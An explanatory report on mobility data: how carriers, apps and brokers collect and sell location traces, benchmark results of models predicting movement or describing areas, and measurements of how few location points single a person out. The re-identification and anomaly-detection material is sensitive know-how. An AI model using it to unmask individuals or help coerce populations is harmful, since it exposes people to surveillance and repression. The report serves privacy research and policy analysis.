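# Population-scale mobility data: what AI models learn from it, how it exposes people, and whether models should refuse to help coerce populations

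## Where mobility data come from and who holds them

Mobility data are records of where people have been and when. Nearly all of them now come from mobile phones. A phone company must know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, a weather app needs the phone's position to give a local forecast, and advertisers pay more to reach people whose location they know. Epidemiologists and transport planners have worked with these records for years, and police forces and armies buy them too. More recently, developers have begun training artificial intelligence (AI) models on them to forecast where a crowd, or one person, will go next.

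Mobility records raise three factual questions: how well anyone can predict mass behaviour from them, how easily their holder can identify one person, and how much power a good forecast gives its owner to steer or coerce a population. They also raise the design question of whether AI companies should build models that refuse to help with such coercion. The answers depend a good deal on what the records contain.

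### One phone in one day

Whenever a phone connects to a nearby mast, the mobile carrier stores a time-stamped entry, which it uses for purposes such as finding weak spots in the network. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about police access to phone locations, the justices repeated figures from an earlier case. The carrier had logged the suspect 101 times a day on average, and each entry placed the phone within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles (about 0.3 to 10 square kilometres). Those records date from around 2011. Carriers have put up many more masts since, so their location records are probably more precise now.

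Ana has also switched on Location History, a Google service with more than 500 million users. As the Supreme Court described it, the service combined GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and masts to fix a phone's position to within about 20 metres, about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. It could also estimate which floor she was on. A circle of 20 metres' radius covers less than a two-hundredth of the area of the smallest mast sector. The *Geofence Warrants Casebook Update* (2026) explains that each fix is an estimate, and that Google attaches a figure in metres to show its confidence in it. Since July 2025 Google has kept this history on users' devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer police demands for the whereabouts of everyone near a crime scene.

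That change did not affect the other apps on the phone. On the bus Ana opens a weather app which, like many apps, contains packages of code from outside companies, called software development kits (SDKs). *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), an investigation of a location-surveillance product, explains that an SDK can potentially read whatever its host app can read. If the weather app may use GPS, so may the SDK, which can send out her coordinates, the time, the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and her advertising identifier, a string of letters and digits that the phone's operating system assigns to the device. Apple and, to a lesser extent, Google have tightened the permissions, so collectors now concentrate on apps that need location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to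 your phone's location trail* also lists Instagram and Candy Crush Saga among the apps that can collect location.

It is harder to tell how often this happens, because the figures come from sales material. Kochava, an American data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data, often from apps and advertising systems), advertised more than 90 location records per device per day, The Record reported. Another broker, Gravy Analytics, claimed 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, or about 17 per device, according to *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, a late-2024 complaint by the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The gap may depend on which devices are counted, since phones that a broker sees only occasionally lower the average. A few dozen points a day is a fair guess for Ana.

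Location data can be less accurate than its decimal places suggest. Gravy's documentation asks for coordinates with at least five decimal places, which the FTC takes to mean that a signal locates someone to within about a metre, close enough to tell which room they are in. But a phone that misjudges its position by 15 metres can still report it to five decimal places. Christl and colleagues note that much of the location data in the advertising trade is inaccurate, as the industry itself admits. They add that this matters little to someone looking for one particular device, as long as the device is in the dataset.

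When Ana reads a free news site at lunch, an auction decides which advertisements she sees. For each one, the site sends advertisers a bid request, a short description of her, and the highest bidder fills the space, all within a fraction of a second. The request can include her advertising identifier, the name of the app or site and, if she has location sharing on, her precise coordinates. If she has it off, a broker can still infer her city from her internet address. FTC staff explain that dozens of bidders may receive the request, though only the winner shows her an advertisement, and that few technical controls stop the others from keeping a copy. The average European's data go out this way a few hundred times a day, according to Christl and colleagues.

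In the evening she tags a restaurant in a post and searches for a pharmacy that is open late. The check-in gives an exact venue, but only when she chooses to post, perhaps a few times a month. The search records the time, her words and at least a rough location. It also gives a hint of where she plans to go, which coordinates lack.

### Traces, pseudonyms and counts

A mobility trace is a time-ordered list of the places where one device, and so usually one person, was recorded. The four traces below are invented and have names attached.

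| Person | 07:00 | 09:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Mill Road | Hospital | Hospital |
| Ben | Mill Road | School | Mosque |
| Chloe | Harbour | School | School |
| Dev | Harbour | Hospital | Mosque |

If the holder replaces the names with codes, the result is pseudonymised data.

| Code | 07:00 | 09:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7F3A | Mill Road | Hospital | Hospital |
| 22C9 | Mill Road | School | Mosque |
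| B510 | Harbour | School | School |
| 0E84 | Harbour | Hospital | Mosque |

Counting people by place and time gives aggregate mobility data, which have no row for any one person.

| Place | 07:00 | 09:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Road | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harbour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| School | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mosque | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The codes hide very little. The data still show that somebody on Mill Road works at the hospital, so anyone who knows Ana will recognise row 7F3A. Advertising identifiers work like these codes, and the advertising industry long described them as anonymous. The FTC disagrees because many businesses link the identifiers to names, addresses and phone numbers.

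The counts leave out much more. Nobody can tell from the last table whether the two people at the mosque live on Mill Road or at the harbour. The counts also omit journeys, so planners who need them often use a flow table, which counts trips between each pair of areas. The hospital's count of one at 13:00 is a privacy risk because it describes a single person.

Aggregated mobility data protect people only from those who can't see the individual traces behind them, and somebody usually holds those traces. In June 2020 the data broker Mobilewalla published a report on the people protesting over the death of George Floyd, with summary figures for their race, gender and whether they lived in the city where they marched. To get the racial breakdown, the company used individual location histories to see which places of worship the protesters' phones had visited before, according to the FTC's *In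 the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*.

### From app to broker to buyer

Ana has probably never heard of any company that sells her movements. Gravy did not collect location data from phones itself. It bought the data from suppliers, some of which had bought it from other suppliers, the advertising market or app makers. One supplier showed Gravy the screen where users had agreed to share their location. The screen opened with "Let's get you some cash" and promised nearby offers, but did not mention resale to brokers. Mobilewalla typically checked the disclosures of three to five apps per supplier, although some suppliers got data from thousands. These are the FTC's allegations, and both companies settled.

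Mobilewalla also collected data directly from the auctions. It bid on behalf of clients and kept the contents of the bid requests even when it lost, which broke the exchanges' rules. The company estimated that about 60 per cent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from this source.

Brokers sell the data in several forms. Gravy delivered raw traces as regular files, offered lists of the devices in a chosen area, and sorted more than 250 million identifiers into over 1,100 marketing groups such as "Early Risers" and "Political Activist". Customers could also search at least three years of history.

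Data sellers' coverage figures need careful reading. Mobilewalla claimed 50 billion signals a day from 2.2 billion devices, but by its own estimate it never held locations for more than about 273 million identifiers in any one year between 2018 and 2020. For many of the rest it had only other details, such as the name of an app. Webloc, the surveillance product that Christl and colleagues examined, covered 500 million devices worldwide, according to a reseller's 2021 proposal. A more recent document on the US immigration agency's purchase of Webloc describes billions of signals a day from hundreds of millions of devices. The investigators could not check Webloc's current coverage or establish where its seller, Penlink, now gets the data. Still, hundreds of millions of phones is a reasonable order of magnitude, since several sellers separately give figures in that range.

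Advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers are the usual buyers. Governments also buy. *Inside Fog Data Science* (Cyphers, 2022) describes a broker that sold data from thousands of apps to federal, state and local police, and *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) reports that the US border agency has tracked phones with advertising data. Academic researchers mostly get pseudonymised or aggregate data under agreements with carriers and brokers. It is less clear how the data reach model developers. One of Gravy's suppliers listed "predictive modeling" among the uses that app users had accepted, so some of these data probably end up in models, though the list doesn't show which models. Legal limits on the trade are patchy. A settlement that the FTC proposed in May 2026 would stop Kochava from selling data tied to sensitive places without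 people's consent (Bloomberg Government, *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data*, 2026), but it would bind only Kochava and its subsidiary.

### What a model adds

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it on movement, developers give it the first part of a trace, have it predict the next place, compare the prediction with where the phone actually went, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. After millions of rounds, the parameters reflect regularities such as hospital shifts and school terms. The finished model can run without the original data, though it may retain some of it. A mobility foundation model is a large model that developers train on many people's movements and then adapt to several prediction tasks. Developers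 train chatbots mainly on text, but a user can give one a table of locations and ask what the table shows.

People use these tools in four ways that are easily confused: prediction, identification, steering and population-level coercion. Prediction means forecasting, for example, that 4,000 passengers will pass through Ana's station on Saturday morning. Identification links a record without a name to a named person, as when someone works out that 7F3A is Ana. Steering changes what people do through messages, incentives, recommendations or restrictions, for example by making tickets cheaper after nine o'clock. Population-level coercion uses threats, penalties or restrictions to make large groups act, or refrain from acting, against their will, as when police shut the station on the day of a march and fine anyone near the square. A restriction is coercion rather than steering if it overrides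 what people want, so closing a street for a marathon only steers drivers, but closing it to keep a district's residents from voting is coercion.

Prediction and control can occur separately. A government can impose a curfew without data, and a shopping centre can predict its visitors' movements accurately without being able to change them. So evidence that a model predicts well does not show that its owner can control anyone.

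Mass collection of location data would be a privacy problem even without AI, but AI reduces the labour needed to use the data. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court quoted an older opinion that following a suspect for long was once "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Phone records removed most of that difficulty and expense, but analysts still had to decide which of millions of traces deserved attention and match them with other records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that powerful AI can now assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale. It wrote this while defending its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, but the US government had made a similar point earlier. A 2024 executive order, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) quotes in a letter on sales of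 location data abroad, warned that hostile states could use AI to find people with hidden government links by matching patterns across unrelated datasets.

I would not push this too far, because much of what Webloc sells needs no AI.

Listing every phone inside a chosen area takes an ordinary database query, and police were requesting such lists years before chatbots existed. An AI model adds most on tasks that have no ready-made query, such as noticing that many people's routines have changed at once. Testing would show how well current models do this.

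The subject also goes beyond privacy because a forecast can affect people whose data the model never used. If a model uses data from Ana's neighbours to predict that a crowd will fill the square by noon, the forecast doesn't identify anyone, so rules about personal data may not apply to it. Police can still use it to decide where to put barriers, and Ana will encounter them even if she doesn't carry a phone.

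Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Benchmarks test how well models predict movements that developers held back from training, usually under fairly ordinary conditions. Statistical studies measure the share of people whom a few location points single out, without naming anyone, and identification attempts test whether someone with outside knowledge can name them. Tests of aggregation and added noise measure how much these methods protect people and how much they reduce accuracy. The best evidence on steering people's movements comes from field experiments that randomly assign messages or payments and then compare where people went. Documented cases can establish that a government or a campaign used location data, but they seldom show how much difference the data made. Tests of chatbots record how a model answers a staged request, which may not match its behaviour inside a real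 surveillance system. Laws and company policies show what is forbidden, but not whether anyone complies.

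## Benchmark studies of models trained on movement data

Researchers train two main kinds of model on the movement data that phones and apps collect. One predicts where individual people will go next. The other estimates facts about the people who live in an area, such as the average income in a postal code.

### Early estimates of predictability

Physicists studied how predictable people's movements are long before these models existed. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song and colleagues used three months of phone records from 50,000 people to find which mast each phone was using in each hour. They then calculated the entropy of each person's sequence of masts, which measures how uncertain the next mast is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. A typical person's entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1.7 (2^0.8) equally likely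 places. From this they calculated that a perfect algorithm could predict the right mast about 93 per cent of the time.

That figure is an upper limit, not the score of a working model. It also includes the hours when people stay put, so eight hours asleep at home make a third of the day's predictions easy. Recent benchmarks report far lower results because they score only predictions of the next stop, usually within a smaller area than a phone mast covers.

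### Predicting a person's next stop

Han, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained MoveGPT, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, to predict the next stop in a mobility trace. Chatbots are trained in a similar way, largely by predicting the next word of a text.

The researchers first reduced each trace to its stops, the places where a person spent some time, and dropped the travel in between. They divided each city into 500-metre squares and the day into 48 half-hour slots, then recorded each stop as a square and a slot, a unit that developers call a token.

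A label like "square 812" means nothing in another city, so MoveGPT describes each square by three features: the mix of venues in it, its position within the city and its popularity. The model turns these into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the square. After training, squares with a similar character in New York and Los Angeles had similar embeddings. The model also takes in the time of day, the day of the week and the length of each stay.

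To make a prediction, MoveGPT condenses the stops so far into one list of numbers and compares it with the embedding of every square in the city. The better the match, the higher the probability it gives that square. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible, where s₁ is the first stop, s₂ the second and so on:

log p(s₂ | s₁) + log p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

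Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the place the person actually went, given the earlier stops. Here is an invented day for Ana, with invented probabilities from a half-trained model.

| Stop | Arrival | Probability the model gave this square | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Road | (start) | | |
| Hospital | 08:30 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Gym | 17:30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
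| Mill Road | 19:00 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The logarithms of the three probabilities add up to about −3.2, which is the logarithm of 0.04, the probability of the whole route (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8). The gym accounts for most of that sum because its probability is only 0.1. If an adjustment raises the gym's probability to 0.2, the sum rises to about −2.5 and the probability of the route doubles to 0.08. MoveGPT adds a similar sum for arrival times.

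The trained model can predict the movements of someone whose data was not used in training. Given that Ana spent the morning at the hospital and an hour at the gym, it would probably rank her home as the most likely next stop, because most people go home in the evening. It works on three-day windows, and none of its inputs identifies the person. A system with years of one person's history might predict that person's movements better.

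The training data contain about 1.5 billion points from 16 American cities in 2016 and 2017, but they are sparse for each person. The New York data include about 307 million points from 940,000 users over a year, an average of less than one point per person per day.

Han and colleagues tested next-stop prediction in six of the cities. The simplest baseline was a Markov model, which uses only how often people go from one square to another. The strongest were UniMove and UniTraj, two earlier foundation models.

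| Model | First choice correct | Correct square among first three |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| UniMove | 21.3% | 34.8% |
| UniTraj | 20.5% | 38.0% |
| MoveGPT | 27.8% | 41.9% |

MoveGPT's first choice was correct 28 per cent of the time, between six and seven percentage points more often than UniMove's, which is a relative improvement of about 30 per cent. A random choice would be correct less than 0.1 per cent of the time, because each of the six cities has more than a thousand squares.

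Some of the gain came from training on several cities together. A smaller version of MoveGPT trained on six cities beat versions trained on one city each by nearly 10 per cent. In a new city, the model needed only 5 per cent of the local data to outperform competing models that trained on all of it without first learning from other cities. So a company or government with plentiful data on some cities could make useful predictions in another where it has little.

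MoveGPT did worse over longer periods. When Han and colleagues gave it one day of movements and had it predict the next, it got 16.0 per cent of the places right, compared with 11.2 per cent for the best rival. They also supplied the arrival times, which someone making a real forecast would not have. MoveGPT can also generate artificial traces. These matched the distances and durations of real trips better than its rivals' traces did, but that does not show whether they protect the people whose data trained the model.

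Prediction will probably improve. *MoveFM-R* (2025) describes a system that adds a language model to MoveGPT's predecessor and raises next-stop accuracy by about 20 per cent. Developers may also gain access to more data, because the method in *Breaking Data Silos* (2025) lets them extend a shared model with synthetic traces without requiring data holders to pool their raw records.

A model that is wrong about most individuals can still accurately predict the size of a crowd. If 1,000 people each have a 30 per cent chance of going to the city centre and choose independently, nobody can say which of them will go, but the total will nearly always fall between 255 and 345. Errors about individuals stop cancelling out when people decide together. If a trade union calls a rally, the total could be 50 or 900, and a model trained on ordinary days can't predict which. Next-stop accuracy doesn't measure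 how well a model predicts the total in either case, because it scores one person's stops at a time.

### Learning what normal movement looks like

A model trained on typical daily movements can also help its owner find people who move in unusual ways. *GPS-MTM* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each stop into the kind of place, such as home, gym or work, and the details of the visit, such as its arrival and departure times. During training, the model reconstructs hidden stops from those on either side. If someone goes from home to the gym, back home and then to work in the morning, and from home to a grocery shop and back in the evening, the model might fill the missing afternoon with lunch at a restaurant and a return to work.

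On simulated data from Los Angeles with 28 kinds of place, GPS-MTM predicted the right kind 60 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on which stops were missing. On real traces from the Geolife dataset, it was right 4 to 9 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from the Geolife test having 198 kinds of place to choose from. Still, a high score on simulated data is weak evidence of how well a model will do on real data.

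Garg and colleagues defend the Geolife result by noting that the model predicted the most common kind of place about as often as it occurred, so it had not just learned to predict that kind every time. This was true in one of their four tests, but in the other three the model predicted the most common kind between 0.65 and 1.62 times as often as it occurred. They also claim in their abstract that GPS-MTM outperforms on these tasks, but their results table includes no other model.

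Han and colleagues directly tested how well models detect abnormal traces. Of the traces that MoveGPT flagged, 87 per cent were abnormal, and it caught 80 per cent of the abnormal ones. The best rival scored 74 per cent on both measures. The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on how common abnormal traces are. The weakest model's flags were right 52 per cent of the time, which suggests that about half the traces in the test were abnormal. If so, MoveGPT wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the normal ones. In a city of a million people where one in a thousand is behaving abnormally, a model with the same error rates would flag about 800 of those people and about 119,000 others.

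Fewer than one flag in a hundred would then be correct, which makes the tool useless for a detective with a small team, but a government willing to question 120,000 people might still want it. "Abnormal" here means little more than unusual, since Han and colleagues give faulty sensors as one possible cause. Garg and colleagues list flagging unusual movement as future work and name security among the possible applications. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded their work.

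### Describing areas instead of people

Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model on data they had already aggregated by American postal code and county, so it uses no individual traces (*General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*).

| Input | What the researchers used for each area | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Search trends | Relative frequency of 1,000 common searches | July 2022 |
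| Maps | Number of venues in each of 1,192 categories | May 2024 |
| Busyness | Visits to each category of venue, combined over a month | First half of 2024 |
| Weather and air quality | Mean, lowest and highest readings | July 2022 |

Agarwal and colleagues took the most care with the search data. For each postal code they took the 500 most common searches, excluding any made fewer than 20 times in the month studied. From the combined list they kept the 1,000 that appeared in the most postal codes, then removed the text, leaving only frequencies. They had no search data for areas with fewer than 1,000 people or smaller than three square kilometres. These steps make it hard to learn anything about one person, but they don't formally guarantee privacy. Agarwal and colleagues write that more sensitive data from sparsely populated places would require differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee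 that a published result changes little whether or not any one person's data was included.

The model is a graph neural network, which is designed for data whose items are linked to one another. Each postal code and county is a point in the graph, linked to nearby areas and to areas where people make similar searches. The model repeatedly updates each area's numbers using those of the areas linked to it, so it can draw on linked areas when an area has no search data. The output is an embedding for each area, which is a list of a few hundred numbers.

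Anyone with the embeddings can then train a much simpler model for a particular task. A health agency that knows the diabetes rate in some counties could train one to estimate the rate in the others from their embeddings.

Agarwal and colleagues measured success with R², the share of the variation between places that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

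Suppose three postal codes have average incomes of 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, and a model predicts 44, 50 and 58. The squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 4 = 20. The squared differences from the average of 50 add up to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. So R² is 1 − 20/200, or 0.9. A model that predicted 50 for every postal code would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

The researchers tested how well the model predicted 27 quantities, 21 of them about health. In the first test, they hid a random fifth of counties, so the model had to fill gaps in the map. In the second, they hid a fifth of the states. They compared the model with distance-based interpolation, which averages nearby known values and gives closer places more weight, and with GeoCLIP, a model trained on geotagged photographs.

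| Method | All tasks, filling gaps | All tasks, unseen states | Income, filling gaps | Income, unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based interpolation | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| GeoCLIP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Search trends alone | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Google's full model | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Search trends alone predicted income almost as well as the full model did, and equally well in states left out of training. Someone with a month of aggregated searches can therefore estimate fairly well which areas are poor, even in a state for which they have no income figures.

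The headline averages slightly overstate the model's performance because they count the 21 health tasks as a single item alongside six others, and the health scores were lower than most. If all 27 tasks count equally, the averages fall to about 0.76 for filling gaps and 0.61 for unseen states. The "true" health values also came from another statistical model, which the US public health agency uses to estimate local illness from census data, so a high score on these tasks partly reflects how well one model can reproduce another's estimates.

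The results were weaker at a finer scale. Agarwal and colleagues trained the model on county figures only, then had it rank the postal codes within each county. The average correlation with the real values was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

These tests also involve little forecasting. Estimating a postal code's income from its neighbours' data, for example, fills in missing information about the present. Only two tasks concerned the future, and in those the embeddings corrected the output of TimesFM, a general forecasting model. The correction reduced the average error for unemployment six months ahead from 11.9 to 11.3 per cent, compared with 11.6 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. For poverty two years ahead, it reduced the error from 32 to 26 per cent, compared with 29 for ARIMA. These gains are much smaller than the gap between 0.34 and 0.68 in the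 income test.

Busyness is the only input to Agarwal and colleagues' model that reflects where people go, and it doesn't record where they came from. They mention flows between areas as a possible addition. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built *MoRA* around these flows, using a network with a billion links between places. It beat earlier models by an average of 12.9 per cent on nine social and economic tasks. This suggests that knowing how people travel between areas helps to describe those areas, although the models differ in other ways too.

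### Results outside the United States

Google has since extended the model to 17 countries and now produces new embeddings monthly. Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, report that the embeddings are comparable across borders, so a model trained on American data can work in Britain or Brazil. They also connected the system to an agent that runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. A user can ask in plain language which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding, and the agent finds the data, runs the models and writes an answer. It can also train a small predictive model on request. This work used to need a dedicated team, so the agent may matter more to a small relief agency or police department than another gain in accuracy would.

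How well the embeddings work depends on the place. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (Zhang, Cleary and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 23 standard variables, such as night-time lights, buildings and roads, for estimating how the population of Brazil, Nigeria and the United States is spread across small areas. With random forests used for both, the embeddings raised R² from 0.67 to 0.76 in the United States and from 0.29 to 0.43 in Brazil. In Nigeria R² rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the embeddings did worse than the standard variables in some states.

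The embeddings tended to help most in large, less developed areas, where the standard variables capture little of how people live. They also worked best at the scale Google had made them for. When Zhang and colleagues combined American postal areas into counties, the standard variables performed better, with an R² of 0.75 against 0.66. This result fits the more cautious view in *Toward Foundation Models for Mobility Enriched Geospatially Embedded Objects*, a Google Research paper, which states that the field still lacks widely adopted models that generalise across tasks.

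### Gaps in the tests

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can predict a protest, a riot or people suddenly fleeing a city, the events a coercive government would most want to predict. Such failures barely change an average score. If a march draws 1 per cent of a city's people on one day of the year, a model that misses every one of those trips loses about 27 correct answers in a million. MoveGPT's data for Washington run from October 2016 to September 2017, so they cover the Women's March of January 2017, but the published accuracy scores average over all days. A separate score for that weekend would measure crowd prediction better than the overall figure.

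Movement also changes over time. Hashemi (2025) argues in *From Points to Places* that training once on a fixed dataset suits text better than movement, because new roads, policies and pandemics alter where people go. Patterns from 2016 were recorded before the pandemic, when far fewer people worked from home. Monthly embeddings, like those in Earth AI, partly address this problem for areas.

Benchmark scores exclude people who are missing from the data. Han and colleagues dropped traces with fewer than five points, which removes many people who seldom use their phones or have turned location off. Google's search data covered more than 95 per cent of the US population, but the rest could be as many as 17 million people, who live disproportionately in small places. MoveGPT's traces do not include age, race or gender. Han and colleagues present this as a safeguard against bias, but it also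 prevents anyone from using these data to check whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

Every benchmark compares a forecast with what people did when nobody acted on it. If the police close a station because a model predicts a crowd there, some travellers will walk, some will use the next station and some will stay at home. Neither the original forecast nor its accuracy on past data can show how many will do each.

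## Statistical measurements of how distinctive location traces are

The traces used to train mobility models are usually labeled with codes instead of names. How much this protects people depends partly on whether anyone else moves as they do. Researchers measure how distinctive traces are with unicity, the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out from a given number of their own recorded points. Each point is a place and a time, such as the hospital at 09:00.

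To calculate unicity, pick one person and draw m points at random from that person's trace. Call the drawn points P, and count everyone in the dataset whose trace contains all of them:

M(P) = number of people whose traces include every point in P

The count can't fall below one, because the person who supplied the points always matches. If it equals one, the points single that person out. Do the same for everyone, and unicity is

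U(m) = share of people for whom M(P) = 1

### A worked example with five people

Here are the four invented traces from earlier, plus a fifth person, Elif.

| Person | 07:00 | 09:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Mill Road | Hospital | Hospital |
| Ben | Mill Road | School | Mosque |
| Chloe | Harbour | School | School |
| Dev | Harbour | Hospital | Mosque |
| Elif | Mill Road | Hospital | Mosque |

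Suppose an acquaintance knows one of Ana's points, chosen at random. Ben and Elif share her 07:00 point on Mill Road, and two other people share her 09:00 point at the hospital. Only her 13:00 point is unique, so one random point singles her out one time in three. If the acquaintance knows two points, there are three possible pairs. Elif also matches the 07:00 and 09:00 pair, but only Ana matches each of the other two, so two random points single her out two times in three. The table gives the same calculation for everyone.

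| Person | One point | Two points | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Elif | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unicity (average)** | **13%** | **60%** | **100%** |

None of the five people goes anywhere unusual, and three of them visit the mosque, but their combinations of points are rare. Any two of Elif's points also fit someone else, though nobody else has all three.

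Unicity is an average, so the 60 per cent doesn't show how much risk varies between people. Two points always single out Chloe but never Elif. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) reports a similar problem in real data from students' online learning records, where some students face much higher risks than the average suggests. Privacy protection usually has to work for those students too.

If the holder of the table merged the hospital and the school into "town centre", Ben and Elif would have identical traces. Two-point unicity would fall from 60 to 20 per cent and three-point unicity from 100 to 60 per cent, but a planner could no longer tell hospital journeys from school runs.

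### Phone records

The best-known measurement is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which used 15 months of call records from 1.5 million customers of one phone company. Such records show a location only when someone makes or receives a call or text, so they have long gaps. Even so, two random points from a person's trace were enough to single out about half the people, and four were enough for 95 per cent, according to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of the field.

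Neighbours and colleagues are more likely to know someone's routine than where they were at four random moments. Zang and Bolot tested that kind of knowledge in 2011 with a month of records from about 20 million subscribers of an American carrier. They ranked each phone's most frequent locations, ignoring the times. The top location alone singled out nobody. The top three singled out about half the subscribers when the locations were whole mast cells, and 85 per cent when they were the smaller sectors within cells. The top two postal codes singled out only 5 per cent. Other accounts of the study quote different numbers because they pick different cases. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for instance, gives up to 35 per cent for the two most-used masts.

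For most people the top two places are home and work. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge counted how many American workers share the same pair. The median worker was in a group of 34,980 people with the same home and work counties, a group of 21 with the same census tracts, and a group of one with the same census blocks, the smallest unit. So at least half of American workers are the only person with their combination of home and work blocks.

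### Country-sized datasets

Larger datasets contain more people with similar location traces, so some critics concluded that country-sized datasets are safe. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated in 2015 that four points from each person's trace would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of call records from a million people, with times to the hour and places to about a square kilometre. Three points singled out 98 per cent of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93 per cent in the full million. Four points singled out 98 per cent of the million. (The newest measurement, in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), put two-point unicity at 97 per cent among 100,000 people in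 Japan.)

To estimate unicity for populations larger than a million, Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model that generates invented traces. The model assigns each invented person ten neighbouring masts and a number of records. It then gives each record an hour and a mast, based on how often real people are active at that hour and return to their favourite places. For 60 million people, about the population of Britain, the estimated four-point unicity was 93 per cent.

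The model's estimates are probably a little high. Its estimate for 20 million people is about 99 per cent, above the 98 per cent the researchers measured for one million, even though adding people can only lower the true figure. When the researchers varied the model's inputs, the estimate for 20 million ranged from 43 to 100 per cent, with an average of 88.

They also worked out a minimum for unicity that doesn't depend on the model. They proved that the unicity curve is convex, so its decline never speeds up as the population grows. Near one million people, four-point unicity was falling by about 1.3 percentage points per extra million. If it kept falling at that rate for another 59 million people, it would lose about 76 points, which gives their published minimum of 22 per cent. With five points, the minimum is 87 per cent. The proof assumes that people move independently of each other,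 which isn't quite true of families, but families are small compared with a country.

Their answer to El Emam turns on how samples mislead. If a dataset covers a fifth of the population, a person's only double is missing from it four times in five, and that person then looks unique by mistake. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't truly unique has exactly one double. Farzanehfar and colleagues tried it on their own records. Two points singled out 86 per cent of a sample of 200,000, and the method reads this as a population in which only 30 per cent are truly unique:

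0.30 + (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.86

The method therefore predicts that 30 per cent of the full million are unique, whereas the measured figure was about 70 per cent. It always gives the lowest value that the sample allows. Someone with ten doubles in the full million would appear unique in the sample only about one time in ten, so if people who aren't unique have many doubles, a high figure in the sample has to come from people who really are unique.

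Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, measured unicity directly at this scale. They had one day of network records from more than 30 million phones in a European country. Each phone averaged 279 events, because the network logs data connections and movements as well as calls. They drew points from 30,000 people's traces and compared them with everyone else's. With five-minute time slots and 200-metre squares, one point hardly ever singled anyone out, two did so for 35 per cent of people, three for 80 per cent and four for 95 per cent. One point typically matched about 300 people nationwide, and two points matched about three.

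That settles the question for detailed records: thirty million other people do not hide anyone who has revealed four precise points.

### Blurring places and times

Holders of location data can round off the times or enlarge the squares. De Montjoye and colleagues found that this lowers unicity only slowly, but Pyrgelis and colleagues got more mixed results. Widening the time slot from five minutes to an hour cut four-point unicity from 95 to 35 per cent. Widening the squares from 200 metres to a kilometre cut it only to 92 per cent, probably because the records give the position of a mast and many one-kilometre squares contain just one mast.

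Most of the protection disappears when the observer knows more points. With ten, the results were as follows.

| Time slot | Side of each square | People whom ten points single out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 km | 97% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2 km | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 25 km | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 125 km | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 125 km | 1% |

Only the last row looks safe, and a record that places someone within 125 kilometres is little use to a transport planner.

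These figures come from a single day, and the length of the record matters. At hourly resolution, four points singled out 35 per cent of people in the one-day data and 98 per cent in Farzanehfar and colleagues' three-month data. The two datasets covered different numbers of people, but they also covered different numbers of hours in which people's locations could differ, 24 in the first and about 2,200 in the second. Someone else may well match Ana's movements on one Tuesday, but probably not over a whole spring. Blurring should therefore help least with long histories, such as the three years or more that the broker Gravy let its customers search.

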